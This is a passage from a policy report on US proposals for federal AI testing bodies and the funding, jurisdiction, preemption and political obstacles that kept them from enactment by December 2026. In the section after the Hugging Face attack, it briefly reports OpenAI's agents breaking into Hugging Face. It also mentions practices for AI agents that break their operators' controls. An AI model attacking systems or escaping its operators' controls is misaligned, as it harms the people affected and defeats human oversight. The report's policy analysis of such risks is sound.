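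OpenAI clearly stands to benefit from a mandatory test that it cannot fail. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) observes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Congress could pass the law and then make it almost meaningless by keeping CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. Publishing the results would still put some pressure on a developer, especially if customers or courts took them into account.

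OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do this before CAISI has working tests, which would leave developers with fewer obligations than before. There is no agreed method for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI suggests that CAISI develop one with the companies it would evaluate. Khan also questions whether the country needs a new industry of assessors for roughly five frontier developers, when the government might assess them faster and more independently itself.

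Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a different system, similar to the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

OpenAI's plan would require a lot of rebuilding at CAISI. In November, the renamed center had no permanent director, and NIST's head was filling in. Two former officials confirmed to the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, while others hoped the connection would bring the center more influence and money.

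### The Institute for Progress and government capacity

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,000 AI company employees asked for ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Its researchers were not sure slowing AI was wise but wanted the government to be ready. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research turned out to be less dangerous than some people fear.

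One of their seven areas is state capacity, meaning the government's ability to understand automated AI research and respond to it. Their approach to slowing down begins with a threshold at which automated research becomes dangerous, so somebody in government would have to know how to set that threshold and recognize when a company had crossed it. They also want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that officials or companies could misuse, which is a reason to be careful about giving one powerful institution control over AI testing.

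Fist and colleagues propose that AI companies publish information about how much of their research they have automated and how they manage the risks. They favor legal requirements for information on risk management and incidents, but would leave companies to share general scientific findings voluntarily. These measures do not need an outside evaluator, so no one has to decide who would choose or pay for one. They are much cheaper than a laboratory, and the published information would be useful to one. But without independent tests, the government would have trouble noticing when a company's account was incomplete.

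### Existing bodies or a dedicated laboratory?

The table shows who would pay for each kind of check and who would choose the evaluator.

| Plan | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | Federal agencies, from existing funds | The government tests models itself | Hacking ability |
| White House accord | The AI company | The AI company | Model safety |
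| FAS assessors | Defense Department | Defense Department | Hacking ability, against classified tests |
| FAS clearinghouse | AI companies, through fees | The clearinghouse | AI systems and company safety claims |
| OpenAI: CAISI evaluation | Federal government | CAISI tests models itself | Capabilities, safeguards and overall risk |
| OpenAI: yearly audit | The AI company | The AI company | Compliance with safety rules |

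Speed is the best reason to use existing organizations. The Defense Department could assign a test under an agreement it already has, while a new laboratory would first need an operator, secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

These alternatives also appear cheaper. Liu's plan would cost at most $50 million a year after the first year, less than the $67 million minimum for running CAISI+ and well under half of the National AI Laboratory's likely budget. But the comparison is misleading because Liu's plan would do far less. With about five frontier developers, its 15 to 30 evaluations a year would allow three to six for each company, enough to test major releases but not to test models continuously during development. The estimate also covers only one type of risk.

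An evaluator's independence from AI companies depends more on who controls its funding and who chooses it than on whether it is a new, dedicated laboratory. An FFRDC funded by the Defense Department has less reason to please the companies than a Commerce Department laboratory, whose sponsor wants to sell American AI abroad. The clearinghouse could also protect auditors' independence fairly well if its fees were secure.

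The stronger argument for a dedicated laboratory is that many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave, even on a simple task such as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight and can miss a serious mistake it made while doing so. An auditor using such a test could approve a dangerous agent in good faith, no matter who pays for the audit.

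Designing better tests is slow research, and a company or agency that needs an answer within 30 days is unlikely to pay for it. A laboratory with a single mission could work on the problem for years and give its methods to CAISI, the defense centers and private auditors. Existing FFRDCs could do some of this research, but their sponsors would have to put it ahead of defense projects that need the same limited staff time.

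## Why none had been enacted as proposed by December 2026

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor any agency had founded a laboratory to do this research. Plausible explanations include a lack of money and the White House's treatment of its own testing office, and each fits some proposals much better than others.

### Where the proposals stood in early December

In their review of November's events, Lau and colleagues reported new outlines, revisions and a House caucus, but no new law on AI testing. Two bills on the subject could still become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

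Jay Obernolte still hoped to pass a House package before the new members took office, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (November 24, 2026). The package would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, or $300 million in all. That is fairly close to O'Brien's CAISI+ plan, whose cheapest version would cost about $356 million for setup and three years of operation. But the package would enlarge an existing office rather than found a laboratory, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

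The other is the annual defense authorization bill. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported in November that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defense spending. The two sides were far apart on the spending total, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the future of both measures uncertain.

Parts of some proposals exist under other names, but none of the proposals has taken effect as written. The Software Engineering Institute's incident team does some of the work that NAIAC proposed for a rapid response team, and the Genesis Mission resembles FASST without the safety research.

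### Most plans never became a bill or a public notice

Hammond's Manhattan Project, NAIAC's rapid response team, CAISI+ and the National AI Laboratory never got bills of their own. The Commerce Department could found the National AI Laboratory without a bill, but it does not appear to have published the required notice. WLRN's September 2026 list of AI bills and planned bills included audits, kill switches, controls on AI agents and a ban on superintelligence, but no laboratory.

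The record of where the plans stopped doesn't explain why nobody took them up. One likely reason is that a proposed laboratory has no employees, contractors or home state, so no senator has a local interest in it. By contrast, Ben Ray Luján, who sponsored the TEST AI Act, represents a state with two of the Energy Department's laboratories. The newest plans also had very little time. The Federation of American Scientists published its plan for an auditor clearinghouse and Mingyan Liu's plan for defense research centers in late September and early October 2026, after the House had left for the election.

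FASST had far more support than the other proposals, with 17 existing laboratories behind it, bills in both chambers and committee approval in each. It still failed, partly because the Senate committee reported its version only six weeks before that Congress ended.

### An office was easier to create than a laboratory

The Biden administration could set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST without a new law, an outside operator or a public notice. By December 2023, NAIAC was asking for money for the institute instead of for its own rapid response team. Members of Congress then wrote bills to give the institute a legal basis.

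The order of events suggests that the office made a laboratory seem less necessary. That explanation fits the rapid response team well but fits CAISI+ and the National AI Laboratory poorly, because both proposals took the office into account and argued that it could not do the job alone.

It also fails to explain why the office stayed so small. A government that preferred an office could have built a large one, as Britain did. CAISI's regular funding is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. (Transformer's ratio of almost six to one also counts CAISI's loan.)

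### The House's $20 million ceiling

A House procedural rule keeps a bill from authorizing more money for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Transformer reported that CAISI's ceiling in June 2026 was $20 million a year, and that the AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's bill to codify the office, would authorize that amount.

Accounts differ on what happened when lawmakers tried to raise it. Transformer's two unnamed sources said the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered his $100 million amendment and then withdrew it. Roll Call's account is probably right, because it quoted what members said at the meeting. The rule could still have influenced his decision to withdraw the amendment, since breaking the rule might have kept the whole bill from reaching the House floor.

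Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a larger sum but wanted to "authorize CAISI in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He may have been referring to the funding ceiling. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, so the bill limited both CAISI's funding and its specialist staff.

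Twenty million dollars is less than a third of what CAISI+ would cost to operate in its cheapest year, and less than a sixth of the National AI Laboratory's likely budget.

However, the ceiling applied to authorizations. CAISI was already receiving about $10 million a year without a statute of its own, and appropriators could have given it more. The ceiling also did not prevent the Commerce Department from founding an FFRDC under its existing powers.

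A shortage of money explains fairly well why there was no full-size laboratory, but not why there was no pilot, which might have cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Officials found money for AI but spent it mainly on putting the technology to use. NIST paid for MITRE's two AI centers, and the Energy Department funded hundreds of Genesis projects.

### Rivalry between Commerce and Energy

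The proposals disagree about which department should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for their evaluation program, while Obernolte, Cantwell and the Federation of American Scientists preferred the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to Energy, Defense or State, Transformer reported, but these were early discussions. Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with careful safety testing, and Energy has supercomputers and national security expertise. But the AI Security and Innovation Act would only provide for a study of other locations for CAISI within Commerce.

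There is no public evidence that the Energy Department or the Commerce Department blocked the other's laboratory. In August 2026 NIST joined the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, contributing work from its manufacturing and infrastructure centers, and CAISI's task force includes Energy Department experts. Rivalry is also an unlikely reason for the failure of plans that had only one possible host. FASST belonged to the Energy Department from the start, and the Commerce Department did not need another department's permission to open the National AI Laboratory.

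The division of jurisdiction among congressional committees is a better documented problem. Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it into 11 bills. The Science Committee approved its share over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte called this "a frustratingly slow process".

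The split also separated testing from safety rules. CAISI's bill went through the Science Committee, while the FRONTIER Act, which would impose duties on developers, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. If only CAISI's bill passed, the government might have more testers without a right to examine models, and if only the FRONTIER Act passed, it might have compulsory audits without good tests.

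### The White House and its testing office

The Trump administration shifted the government's focus from AI safety to competitiveness in 2025, and in 2026 it weakened its testing office, CAISI. Collin Burns was removed as CAISI's director after four days, which Transformer attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. CAISI's published assessments stopped in June, and members of Congress asked for an explanation in August.

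By July the government had also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the test results apparently had little influence on the decision.

Trump also spoke out against new rules. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that AI would not be stopped during his presidency, as Solender reported. He blamed "negative forces" for the concerns that several AI executives had raised, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on September 29 Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating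 them.

These events and statements are well documented, but it is only an inference that the administration distrusted CAISI as a whole. The president requested nearly three times CAISI's 2026 funding, and CAISI kept testing models. On October 16 it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents. These cover cases in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Transformer concluded in July that CAISI was not under threat but had been "sidelined".

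Opposition to regulation is also a weak reason to reject a laboratory, because a laboratory can test models without placing any duty on companies. Such opposition explains the failure of Hawley and Blumenthal's compulsory evaluations much better than the failure of the National AI Laboratory, which the Federation of American Scientists designed to support the president's own AI Action Plan. The halt to CAISI's reports is more relevant, because an administration that does not want a small office to publish its findings has little reason to fund a larger one that would publish many more.

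The Trump administration's priorities cannot explain why no proposal was enacted before 2025. NAIAC and the Energy Department made their proposals under President Biden, who was ordering agencies to test AI for dangerous abilities. From 2025 on, the administration's priorities are probably the most important cause, because the Commerce Department already had the power to start a pilot and found money for other AI centers.

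### The dispute over state laws

Preemption of state laws is the best documented reason the Great American AI Act stalled. The June draft would have given CAISI more money and a legal basis, and would also have placed a three-year limit on state laws about how companies build AI models. Most Democrats thought the limit was too broad, and Transformer reported that the limit "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress.

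Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, and parts of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. Federal rules would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). People who agreed had little reason to give up state protections in exchange for the draft's federal rules.

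The draft thus tied an expansion of CAISI, which both parties supported, to preemption, which divided them. The AI Security and Innovation Act left preemption out, and the Science Committee approved it in late June. Almost three months later the full House had still not voted on it, so preemption cannot be the only obstacle. House leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

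Obernolte suggested recombining the separate bills for a December vote. That would save floor time, but it could bring back the old argument if the package limits state laws.

Preemption has little to do with the laboratory proposals. The National AI Laboratory would not regulate anyone, so creating it would not require displacing state laws. FASST mainly concerned the government's own laboratories, and state laws are unlikely to have delayed it either.

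### After the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made AI a much more urgent issue in Congress, but lawmakers mostly proposed rules rather than a laboratory. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add requirements for containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for a regulator similar to those for nuclear energy and aircraft. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve advanced systems, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

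Advocacy groups had similar priorities. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI (2026)). Their letter did not ask for a public laboratory. Representative Sam Liccardo said disclosure and outside audits were easier to pass because both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported them. No comparable coalition had formed behind a laboratory.

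The government reacted very differently to the Morris worm in 1988, when DARPA founded CERT within 12 days. One likely reason is that the worm's victims mainly needed technical help, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading AI company, so people wanted more control over AI companies.

The new interest in rules came too late to explain the earlier failures. When the attack happened, Hammond's proposal was three years old and CAISI+ was a year old. Congress did not quickly pass the rules either. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, described dozens of lawmakers promoting AI proposals but reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass them. Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats unsuccessfully asked Johnson to cancel the autumn recess for a vote on AI safeguards.

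The government would still need a laboratory under binding rules. On November 10 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to let the NSA review their most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline, so models could be released unexamined if the government had too few testers. Gottheimer said that outside testing organizations lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

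### What the November elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker of the House in January. Crowell & Moring reported that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Many of those voters may have been thinking of data centers, so the result is not clear evidence of support for a testing laboratory. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers.

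Democrats will chair all the committees that handle these proposals. The House Science Committee's position on CAISI may not change much, because Babin and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, both already supported more money for it. Democratic leaders will also decide which bills reach the House floor, which is a bigger change. They could also change the rule behind the $20 million ceiling without the approval of the Senate or the president.

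The new majority may not put AI under one committee. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster discussed a select committee with Jeffries before the election, and in October he declined to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one. Without such a committee, a bill that combines testing, safety rules and defense work would still have to pass through several committees.

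The defense committees will also get new leaders, and Democrats have promised closer oversight of the Defense Department's contracts. Both changes could affect Liu's plan to have the department assign AI tests to its research centers. House Democrats are also investigating Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip exports to China. They might hesitate to give his department a new laboratory, especially one that would advise on export controls.

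AI companies want the new Congress to act as well, though not necessarily on a laboratory. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, asked for safety standards two days after the election. The group also hoped for more attention to consumer protection and wider access to AI's benefits.

Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. A laboratory might face less resistance from Trump than new rules would, because it would not have to restrict companies.

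Based on the deadline in Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the president's Super Intelligence Force should report in early February 2027 on the government's role in managing AI. That is about a month after the new committee chairs take over.
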